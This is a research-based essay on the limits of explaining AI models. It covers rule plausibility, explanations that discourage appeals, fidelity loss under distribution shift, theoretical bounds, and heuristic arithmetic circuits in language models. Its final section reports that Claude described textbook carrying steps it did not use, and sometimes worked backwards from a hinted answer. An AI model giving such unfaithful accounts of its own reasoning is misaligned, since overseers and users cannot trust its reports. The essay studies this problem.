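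The form of the rules also affects how well people can use them. Lage and colleagues cite a credit-scoring study by Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in which people were more accurate with a table that listed every combination of conditions than with the other kinds of model tested. They also cite Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016), who found that people described a model's boundaries faster and more accurately with an unordered set of rules than with an ordered list.

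These studies used different data and tasks, and some explained single decisions while others explained whole models. Bin Rawshan's results show that such differences can change which explanation ranks higher. For the same participants, the tree beat weights on mushrooms but would have looked like the worse explanation in a study that used only wine and hid the explanation during the test. A lender would therefore do better to test its own explanations on its own applicants than to look for a general answer in this literature.

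### Noticing when the model is wrong

In all these tasks, people predict or check a decision without judging whether it is good. A loan officer who reviews a model's decisions also needs to notice its mistakes, and one might expect that seeing how the model works would help.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with models that predict the prices of flats. In an early version of the work from 2017, cited by Lage and colleagues, people found long explanations and black boxes harder to simulate than short, visible models. The 2021 version, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, describes experiments with about 3,800 people. Those who could see a model with few features were better at predicting its output but did not follow its predictions more closely. They were also worse at detecting and correcting the model's large mistakes than people who could not see how it worked.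 The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

The models were weighted sums, so a one-line rule might not have the same effect. Still, the result shows that people who can predict a model's output won't necessarily supervise it well. A loan officer busy checking the points in a score may not notice that the file lists a monthly income as a yearly one.

### When people find longer rules more convincing

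*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) calls a rule comprehensible if people can apply it to new cases without mistakes, and plausible if they are willing to accept it as an explanation. "The temperature rises on odd-numbered days" is comprehensible but not plausible. Designers of rule-learning programs usually assume that people find shorter rules easier to accept, which the paper argues confuses the two properties.

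The evidence that smaller models are easier to understand is mixed. Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently as models grew, and a later study of decision trees also found that larger trees were harder to use. But when Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students which models they found more understandable, the students chose larger ones for data about employment and smaller ones for contact lenses. The researchers thought this was because the students knew more about employment and could make sense of the additional steps. In a 1993 study, medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred an explanation that listed all the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

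Doctors may have a good reason for this preference. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish rules that pick something out from rules that describe it. A trunk is enough to recognise an elephant, but someone who wants to know what elephants are like also needs to hear about their size, ears and tusks. Similarly, a single test result might be enough to separate two diseases, yet leave a doctor wondering whether the rest of the case fits.

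Fürnkranz and colleagues then ran their own test, showing online participants pairs of rules and asking which was more plausible. The rules in each pair led to the same kind of conclusion and covered similar numbers of cases. For example, one rule might classify a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, and the other if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The participants were not experts and had to rely on common sense.

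The team collected 1,002 judgements of 158 pairs of rules and calculated the rank correlation between length and plausibility. The correlation would be 0 if length made no difference and 1 if people's preference for the longer rule always grew with the difference in length. It was 0.37 for mushrooms (from only ten pairs), 0.20 for the quality of life in cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People did not clearly prefer shorter rules in any of the four areas.

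A possible reason is that people misread "and". In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Each extra condition makes a description fit fewer people, but can also make the description sound more like the person.

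To test whether people prefer longer rules because they misread "and", Fürnkranz and colleagues gave a new group of participants the same mushroom and city rules, along with questions that checked whether they understood the word correctly. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). Misreading "and" therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

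In another experiment, people also saw how often each rule had been right. For example, a rule about English-language films was right about 518 of 995 films, or 52%, while a longer rule that also required a release date in 2010 was right about 29 of 55, or 53%. The percentages influenced people's judgements (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films did not (−0.08). Yet with only 55 films, a difference of one percentage point is almost no evidence that the longer rule is better.

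A lender could easily exploit these tendencies, even by accident. An applicant may find "you have two missed payments, you are using 95% of your limit and you changed jobs last year" more convincing than "you have two missed payments", even if only the missed payments affected the decision. An applicant may also be impressed that a rule matched the model on 100% of past cases without asking how many cases there were.

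### Explanations that discourage appeals

People who receive an explanation of a decision against them also have to choose whether to challenge the decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, gives the results on scales from one to seven.

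| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The explanations seem to have worked largely by making people feel respected. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to this feeling. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them.

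The participants were imagining a ruling, and people who stood to lose their home or liberty might react differently. A larger limitation is that the study compared explanations with no explanation, so it doesn't show whether people would have trusted an inaccurate explanation less than an accurate one. The experiments on plausibility give some reason to doubt that they would, since participants were often swayed by features that had little to do with whether a rule was reliable.

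*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, an article on the right to an explanation in court, gives two reasons for letting people contest decisions: it helps correct errors, and it respects their dignity. An explanation can respect people's dignity but make errors less likely to be corrected, because people who feel that a court has treated them with respect may accept a ruling they should have challenged.

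Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group would normally appeal. The lender then adds a polite explanation that lowers the appeal rate to 40% for everyone. It receives 90 fewer appeals that would have failed, but 10 wrongly refused applicants who would have appealed now do not. A good explanation would show correctly refused applicants why they were refused, so fewer of them would appeal, and would help wrongly refused applicants spot the error, so more of them would appeal. An experiment could test for this by putting a mistake into some of the decisions and measuring appeal rates separately for decisions with and without one.

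Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need to know what a system is for, as well as how it weighs the facts, to decide whether and how to contest a decision. A rule that names the wrong facts can mislead people who appeal, because they will probably focus on those facts instead of the ones the model used.

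## How far a short rule can match a complex model

A rule can agree with a model on every decision so far and still cite the wrong facts. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes the simplest case, in which two features have always occurred together and the black box uses one while the explanation uses the other. The explanation has 100% fidelity until the features stop occurring together.

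Suppose 300 of a lender's 1,000 past applicants had both missed payments and high balances, and the other 700 had neither. The model declines people with high balances and the rule declines people with missed payments, so they agree on all 1,000. The lender then opens a branch in a new town, where 30% of applicants have missed payments and 30% have high balances, but the two are unrelated.

| 1,000 applicants in the new town | High balance (model declines) | Low balance (model approves) |
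|---|---|---|
| Missed payments (rule declines) | 90 | 210 |
| No missed payments (rule approves) | 210 | 490 |

The rule and the model now agree on 580 applicants, so fidelity has fallen to 58%, although neither has changed. A rule can agree closely with a model and still omit an attribute that the model relies on. Running the model on altered files could reveal such an omission, but collecting data on more applicants from the old town never would.

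Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but fidelity still falls when the population changes. Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 31,000 defendants from two US states, 19,000 students from two school districts and 22,000 patients from two California counties. They fitted explanations of a neural network to data from one place and tested them on data from the other. MUSE is an older method that produces rule sets, and ROPE is their own method.

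| Data | MUSE, where fitted | MUSE, elsewhere | ROPE, where fitted | ROPE, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 75% | 59% | 82% | 77% |
| School | 66% | 51% | 73% | 71% |
| Health | 79% | 61% | 84% | 78% |

ROPE makes several slightly altered copies of each case. It counts a rule as wrong about a case if the model decides any of the copies differently from the rule. This penalises the missed-payments rule, because changing only the balance can reverse the model's decision. The ROPE figures in the table come from fitting a separate set of rules to each of several groups of similar cases. With a single set for everyone, fidelity on the bail data was 64% where the rules were fitted and 61% in the new state. This was a smaller drop than MUSE's, but fidelity in the new state was only two percentage points higher than with MUSE.

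### Simplified networks on new brackets

Researchers who study the inside of a network often simplify one part of it and examine the result. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such a simplified version still behaves like the original on new inputs. The experiments used small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer's distinctive step, attention, computes how much information each position in a text should take from each earlier position. It compares a list of numbers for the current position, called the query, with a list for each earlier position, called the key.

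The networks learned to complete strings of nested brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. After "([]{", the only closing bracket allowed is "}". To predict it, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The first layer of the trained networks seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the open bracket.

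Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- They kept only the few dimensions along which the queries and keys varied most.
- They grouped similar queries and similar keys into clusters, and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made each position take information only from the earlier position with the highest score, instead of from a mixture of positions.

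The original networks were always right on familiar structures with new combinations of bracket types, and keeping only four dimensions changed almost none of their predictions. On structures that weren't in the training data, the original networks were still nearly always right, but the four-dimensional versions often gave different predictions. Clustering gave the same pattern, so judging the networks by these simplified versions would have meant underestimating them.

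The third simplification had the opposite fault of slightly outperforming the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. It matched the original on both familiar and new structures.

Friedman and colleagues think the first two simplifications keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. The coarse information is enough for familiar strings, so a researcher would not have learned from the results on those strings that the finer distinctions mattered.

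They then tried a more practical task, predicting the next character in computer code. They trained four-layer transformers on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. (Each layer has several heads, which carry out attention in parallel.) When the original model predicted correctly, the simplified versions matched it less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. Deeper nesting in the Java code made no clear difference, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the next bracket.

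The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name used earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these predictions to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. That head appears to copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current characters and repeating what followed.

These networks are tiny, and the simplifications are cruder than current methods, which rebuild a network's activations from a large set of simpler features. But in November 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed the faithfulness of such proxies as an open problem. A proxy may contain features and pathways that the original network lacks. The paper proposes changing the same intermediate value in both and checking that their outputs change in the same way. It also suggests looking for a theorem that limits how much the two can differ internally when their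 outputs match to a given degree.

### Networks that agree until the test changes

Networks trained on the same data can also follow different rules without anyone noticing. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore succeed on this data either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets.

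All 270 networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The team then tested them on strings such as "())(()", which has three brackets of each kind but is not properly nested. Some networks rejected these strings, as the nesting rule requires. Others accepted them, as a rule that only checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets would. A small third group accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket.

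Those networks cannot have used that third rule on familiar strings, because it would have misjudged half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, no single short rule of this kind describes them. Counting fits their behaviour only on familiar strings, and the first-bracket rule fits it only on new ones.

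The networks' attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule they would follow on new ones. For example, the presence of certain attention heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule. But when the team switched those heads off, the networks followed the rule more closely, so the heads had been weakening that behavior. An observation from inside a network can therefore help predict what the network will do without correctly explaining how it does it.

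*Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how networks are trained, recommends new kinds of input as a general test of explanations. These inputs should leave the proposed mechanism intact but break the shortcuts that used to accompany it. For the lender, that means testing the explanation on applicants whose missed payments and balances are no longer correlated.

Sometimes the stand-in is another complex model. Companies often sell access to a language model without releasing its weights, so outsiders study the internals of an open model instead. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages. They recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes", then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage and measured the change.

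For a typical pair of models, one model's answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deleting sentences on one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other. This suggests that models can agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the passage. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because some of the agreement on answers reflects that both models were right. For one pair, the figure for answers was 66% across all questions, but 42% for questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 35% for those whose correct answer was "no".

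### More functions than short descriptions

A better method might find rules that avoid these failures, but simple counting proves that some models have no rule that is both short and exact.

Suppose a lender records five yes-or-no facts about each applicant. These facts can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A decision function assigns "approve" or "decline" to each combination, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible functions.

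Functions can be described in zeros and ones using many different languages. In one such language, the first five digits show which facts to count, and the next three show how many of them must be true to decline. "10110 010" means "decline if at least two of facts one, three and four are true". There is one string of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on up to 2²⁰ of length twenty. That makes 2²¹ − 1 strings, or about 2.1 million, and each describes at most one function. So in any such language, fewer than one function in 2,000 has a description of 20 bits or less.

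A cleverer language can give short descriptions to different functions, but not to more of them. Writing out the decision for each of the 32 applicants always works and takes 32 bits. With twenty facts instead of five, the complete list takes more than a million bits.

The counting argument covers all possible functions, most of which look like the result of tossing a coin for each applicant. No lender would want such a function, and training on real borrowers is unlikely to produce one. So although the argument proves that some functions have no short description, it cannot show whether the lender's model is one of them.

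### The shortest exact description

A standard measure of how simply a function can be expressed is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on every input. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which is the same for every function.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to prove that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. K(f) is the model's complexity, and K(g) is the explanation's.

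1. Suppose that K(g) < K(f), and that g gives the same output as f on every input.
2. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) ≤ K(g), which contradicts the first line.

A model's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the function it computes, not on its number of parameters. The small lending network described at the start has 14,100 weights, which take up about 56 kilobytes at four bytes each. If the trained network declined exactly those applicants who use more than 75% of their credit limit, one line of code would describe it perfectly. A network a thousand times larger could compute the same function. The network's file and the code that runs it together form one program that computes the function, so their combined size is only an upper limit on the function's complexity.

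No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short exact rule proves that the complexity is low, but failing to find one, even after years of searching, usually doesn't prove that none exists. So the lender can't use the theorem to decide whether to keep looking.

The theorem also does not show how often the explanation is wrong. It could be wrong for half of all applicants, for one in a billion, or only for applicants who could not exist. Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The two-line proof alone does not support that conclusion, because it rules out only an error of exactly zero.

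Rao also gives an upper limit on how long an explanation needs to be for models whose output changes gradually. The method divides each feature into bands and records one estimate for each combination of bands. With ten bands per feature, two features need 100 estimates, six need a million, and the lender's forty would need 10⁴⁰. This limit comes from one crude, general method, and many models have far shorter descriptions, such as a single number for a model that gives every applicant the same risk.

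### An inequality for language models

A language model's output is a text, and the same question can produce different answers on different occasions. In May 2026 Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a limit that applies to such models. They show that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

- The model works in a complex environment, where good answers take a lot of information to specify.
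- It performs well, meaning that it gives good answers a high probability.
- People can understand the explanation, which requires at least that it be short.
- The explanation is completely faithful, so that a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every possible answer as precisely as anyone likes.

For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a completely faithful explanation *e* of how the model responds to *x*, the inequality is

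−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives the answer, so the first term is small when the model performs well. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the question or the answer. In words, the penalty for imperfect prediction plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the answer, apart from small corrections. The same inequality holds for averages over many questions and answers.

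An explanation can serve as part of a program that produces the answer. Since the explanation determines the probability of every answer, a standard code can pick out the actual one with about −log₂ Q(y|x) further bits, using short codes for likely answers and long codes for unlikely ones. Marking where the explanation ends adds a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of its length. The explanation, the end marker and the code together produce the answer, so their total length cannot be less than that of the shortest program that does so.

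Suppose someone asks a model for the birth dates of 100 named people, all born in the past century. Each date takes about 15 bits, because there are about 36,500 possible days, so the answer takes about 1,500 bits unless the dates follow a pattern. If the model gives the correct list a probability close to 1, the first term is almost zero. Leaving the constant aside, a completely faithful explanation must then have at least 210 characters. For a million people it would need more than two million characters, and an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long, because it has to contain the facts that the model has stored.

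"The model gives the person's date of birth" is short, true and informative, but a program cannot calculate any dates from it, while a person with a reference book can look them up. If the program that interprets the explanation had the reference book built in, the inequality would still hold, but the constant c would be so large that the explanation would no longer have to be long. This matters for human readers, who bring a great deal of knowledge to any explanation.

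The inequality is also weak when answers are complex only because they are random. A thousand coin tosses take about 1,000 bits to write down, but "every toss is heads with probability one half" fully describes a model that predicts them as well as possible. The first term is then also 1,000 bits, which leaves none for the explanation to supply. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the two quantities can be close but argue that they generally are not.

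The inequality also does not limit rules for single lending decisions. A program that prints "approve" or "decline" is very short for any applicant, so C(y|x) is close to zero. The limit does matter for the letter that a lender's chatbot writes to the applicant.

Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Their proof covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave the limits on partial ones to future work.

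### When a small tree can reach any accuracy

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, do allow errors. They ask how deep a decision tree must be to imitate a given yes-or-no model, where depth is the largest number of questions the tree asks about any case. They fix the kind of question that the tree may ask, and consider every possible population of cases. If the permitted questions are simple enough (technically, if they have finite "VC dimension"), exactly one of three things is true:

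1. In some population, no tree can get as close to the model as one might want.
2. In every population, trees can get as close as one wants, but no limit on depth that depends only on the required accuracy holds for all populations.
3. A single fixed depth is enough for every population and every level of accuracy short of perfection.

The paper's example of the first situation is a model that outputs "yes" for points inside a circle and "no" for points outside it. If the tree can use only a point's horizontal position, it must treat two points on the same vertical line alike, even when one is inside the circle and the other is above it.

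If each question in the tree can test which side of any straight line a point lies on, the tree can surround the circle with a polygon, and more sides give a better fit. But if all the points in a population lie very close to the circle's edge, a polygon with few sides gets many of them wrong. For any fixed number of questions, there is a population that needs more.

In the third situation, no points ever fall in a narrow ring just outside the circle. A polygon whose edges stay within the ring then makes no mistakes. For a ring one tenth as wide as the circle's radius, eight sides are enough, because the corners of an eight-sided polygon drawn around the circle stick out by about 8% of the radius. A ring one hundredth as wide requires 23 sides. The tree tests a point against each side in turn and returns no as soon as the point is outside one of them.

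The lender's boundary between income and debt belongs to the second group if both can take any value and each split in the tree can test only one of them. Adding income minus debt as an input moves the boundary to the third group, with a tree depth of one.

Surprisingly, nothing lies between the second and third situations, so no model needs a slightly deeper tree for each further gain in accuracy. The proof works by combining weak trees. If trees of some fixed depth can beat guessing by a fixed margin in every population, then a majority vote among a fixed number of them can get as close to the model as desired. The vote can be written as one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every endpoint of the first, a copy of the third to every endpoint of the result, and so on.

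A tree of fixed depth may still be far too large for people to read. Fifteen trees of depth three combine into a tree of depth 45, which could have 35 trillion endpoints. The fifteen small trees, with an instruction to follow the majority, would be much easier to read. Bressan and colleagues prove only that a suitable tree exists. They do not address how to find it or how much data that would take.

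### Allowing for some mistakes

Allowing a few mistakes makes a large difference to the counting argument. Five yes-or-no facts distinguish 32 possible applicants. If a description may be wrong about one of them, it can stand for 33 functions, the one it describes exactly and the 32 that differ from it on a single applicant. Multiplying 33 by the number of short descriptions and dividing by the 2^32 possible functions gives an upper limit on the share of functions that short descriptions can cover.

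| Mistakes allowed | Fidelity | Functions per description | Largest possible share with a description of 20 bits or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 96.9% | 33 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 529 | 26% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 5,489 | no limit from counting |

With twenty facts, the same method shows that almost every function needs a description of more than 550,000 bits, even if the description only has to match the function on 90% of possible applicants. That is about half the length of the full list, but still far more than anyone could read. The rules fitted to language-model classifiers could match 75% to 98% of decisions with at most 16 variables because those classifiers are nothing like random functions on the texts people write.

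A short rule can also fail to match the complex model in the cases that matter most. In several of the tests in *Faithful to What?*, a surrogate that closely matched a neural network predicted outcomes less well than even a linear formula fitted directly to the data. If a lender pays for a complex model because it handles a few unusual borrowers better, the rule may explain the model's decisions about everyone except those borrowers.

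Short rules have a statistical advantage because there are so few of them. Suppose a lender searches all 2.1 million descriptions of 20 bits or less and finds a rule that matches the model on every one of 400 randomly chosen applicants. A rule with a true fidelity below 95% would have a chance of less than 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about one in a billion, of passing that test. Across all 2.1 million descriptions, the chance that any such rule passes is below 0.3%. The lender can therefore be more than 99% confident that the rule's fidelity is at least 95%. If the lender tests a single finished rule on new applicants, 90 matches out of 90 are enough for 99% confidence.

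Statisticians call a guarantee of this kind "probably approximately correct". In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to trees that make some mistakes on the cases used to fit them. They extracted trees from language models based on BERT, an older Google model, to show which occupations the models associated with men or women.

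Such a guarantee holds only for new cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. The missed-payments rule would have matched the model on all 400 applicants in the old town and qualified for the guarantee, but it would still have matched the model on only 58% of applicants in the new town.

An explanation can also be shorter if it covers fewer cases. For applicants who owe £20,000, "approve if income is at least £30,000" gives the same decisions as the full staircase of rules on income and debt. Rao proves more generally that an explanation limited to one region can be much simpler than one for the whole model. The simpler rule helps only if someone has checked it in the region where people will use it.

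*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) shows how an average can hide a formula's failure near the point it is supposed to explain. Burger trained a small network on two-dimensional data and chose 50 points where it gave two answers almost equal probability. For each point, Burger fitted a simple formula to the network's outputs at 3,000 random points in the surrounding area and tested it on 4,500 others. The typical gap between the formula's probability and the network's was 23 percentage points across the whole area, but 33 percentage points close to the point being explained. Only about 4% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the average.

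The test cases may describe people who could not exist. Burger copied real people's records from census data on income and added random noise to age, working hours, capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the copies broke a basic constraint, for example by having negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between the figures did not help. A lender that measured fidelity on such copies would mostly be measuring how well its rule and model agree on impossible cases.

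## What neural networks compute in place of a short rule

Arithmetic is a good test of what a network computes because people know a short, exact rule for it. To subtract 68 from 226, schoolchildren work from right to left and borrow from the next column when a digit is too small. A network that solves such problems might have learned this procedure, found another that always works, or memorised answers from its training data. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that four language models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple pattern detectors whose small contributions add up to an answer. This falls between memorising answers and following a single overall procedure.

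Most of Nikankin and colleagues' results come from Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They gave it problems such as "226 − 68 =" to complete. The model converts each whole number up to 1,000 into a single symbol before calculating, so its input does not contain the separate digits that the procedure taught in school needs. They note that models that take in one digit at a time might work differently.

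### Swapping activations to find the circuit

Each layer of the model has attention heads and a block of neurons. A neuron is a unit that computes one activation, like each of the hundred in a layer of the lender's network. To find the circuit, the subset of components that carries out the task, the team swapped activations between problems:

1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and store the activations.
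2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the output of one attention head or block of neurons with the stored one.
3. Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and that of 38, the answer to the other problem, rises.
4. Repeat this for every component, and average over many problems.

Suppose one swap lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The team's measure averages the two relative changes, (0.8 − 0.4)/0.4 = 1 and (0.03 − 0.01)/0.01 = 2, which gives 1.5. A component that is not involved in arithmetic scores about zero.

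The model needed only six attention heads each for addition, subtraction and division, and only 20 for multiplication. Three of these heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position in the text, where the blocks of neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer.

To check that these components were sufficient, the team replaced every other component's activations with their averages over all the arithmetic problems, which removes any information about the particular problem. They then divided the model's score for the right answer by its highest score for any answer. If this ratio is 1 for the full model, 0.2 when every component is averaged out and 0.968 when only the circuit is left intact, the circuit preserves (0.968 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.96 of the difference between the first two ratios.

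The real circuits averaged 0.96, from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this measure "faithfulness", but like fidelity it compares outputs and does not show what steps the circuit takes. An average of 0.96 also doesn't mean that the circuits get 96% of problems right, since any ratio below 1 on a problem means that the circuit ranks a wrong answer above the right one.

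### How weak hints add up to 158

The team next swapped the activations of single neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score, although the important neurons differed considerably between the four operations. The team then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and used a lens like the one in J-Miner to check which answers the neuron makes more likely. One neuron is highly active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

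Other neurons respond to numbers with a particular remainder, such as 2 when divided by 3, or a particular pattern of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units. Some respond when the two numbers are equal. In division, some favour a small set of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

The table shows how such hints can single out 158. The first hint comes from the neuron just described, and the other three are invented examples of types the team found. For simplicity, each hint adds one point to every number that fits it.

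| Hint about the result | 148 | 152 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

None of these hints narrows the answer much alone. The first fits 31 numbers and the last fits a third of all numbers, but only 158 fits all four. If one of the ranges or the remainder were removed, 158 would still be the best match, but removing the last digit would tie it with 152 and 155.

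Some real hints concern only one of the numbers in the problem, for example that 226 is even. That alone doesn't favour any answer, but neurons in later layers could combine it with the fact that 68 is also even to raise the scores of even results.

### Do the patterns explain the answers?

A program compared the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation with a list of such patterns, and 91% matched at least one. The standard for a match was fairly loose. If 1,000 problems fit a pattern, for example, the program took the 1,000 problems on which the neuron contributed most and counted a match if at least 600 of them fit the pattern. The list was also long, with 83 possible remainder patterns for the result alone, so each neuron had many chances to match.

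Switching neurons off provides better evidence. When the team switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy on the problems that fit its pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The remaining accuracy makes sense if several hints support each answer, as in the table. Some neurons also miss problems that fit their pattern.

In a second test, the team used only a problem and its correct answer to work out which patterns applied, then switched off neurons labeled with those patterns. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with other labels. The labels are therefore at least partly accurate descriptions of what the neurons do, though the team chose the categories by eye and acknowledges that the model's own distinctions may differ.

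A bag of hints can fail in ways that the school procedure cannot. The team compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of hints did not cause the errors, but the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. Someone who knew only the list of patterns could not have predicted which problems the model would get wrong.

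Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in its training, and it did not seem to use some other method first. The hints accumulated gradually, and even in the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

Networks can learn a complete algorithm under other conditions. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, describe a transformer built to add whole numbers. They verified its algorithm and the circuit that carries it out, including rare cases, and know of no inputs on which it fails. So the bag of heuristics results from how general language models learned arithmetic from ordinary text, not from a limit on what a transformer can compute.

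### The same sum in digits, words and code

A label such as "result between 150 and 180" would be more useful if it also applied when the same subtraction appeared in a sentence. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this on three Llama models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), writing each problem as digits, as a word problem and as Python code. Format strongly affected accuracy. Llama3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in digits, 97% in code and 65% in words.

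The team identified the most important neurons for each of the three formats and kept those common to all three. These shared neurons were nearly sufficient for addition and subtraction when the team averaged out the other neurons in the later layers. Averaging out the shared neurons instead quickly destroyed performance, while averaging out the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit, and that this circuit is in the wrong state in the failed runs.

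But these neurons are in the layers that produce the answer, so activations copied from a correct run probably contain much of the answer. The repairs are therefore stronger evidence that the formats share a way of representing answers than that they share a way of calculating them.

The labels were less consistent across formats than the neurons were. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, ranging from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition. The disagreement was often partial, because a neuron can have several labels and any two formats shared about three quarters of them. A researcher who labeled a neuron using problems written in digits would therefore often have to revise the labels for word problems.

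### When a model describes its own arithmetic

Asking a language model how it got an answer can be an unreliable substitute for this work, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel paths: one estimates the rough size of the sum, and another determines its last digit. The first put the sum near 92, the second gave a last digit of 5, and the closest number that fits both is 95.

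The component that handles "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was also active in very different texts. One was a citation of volume 36 of a journal that started in 1960. The model had to supply the volume's year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found 95, its output described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and most readers would accept the explanation, but it does not describe the paths the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people write, but had to learn to calculate them directly. Training could therefore improve both the model's answers and its explanations without making the explanations more accurate about how it calculates.

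The researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and can introduce artefacts, so they cannot rule out a carrying step in the part it misses. But the parallel paths account for the answer without one, and the researchers found nothing that corresponds to carrying.

A model's written explanation sometimes matches its internal computation, but accurate and inaccurate explanations can look equally convincing. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem, its written steps matched an internal step that computed the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its written steps sometimes included a calculation that researchers found no trace of inside the model. When it was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

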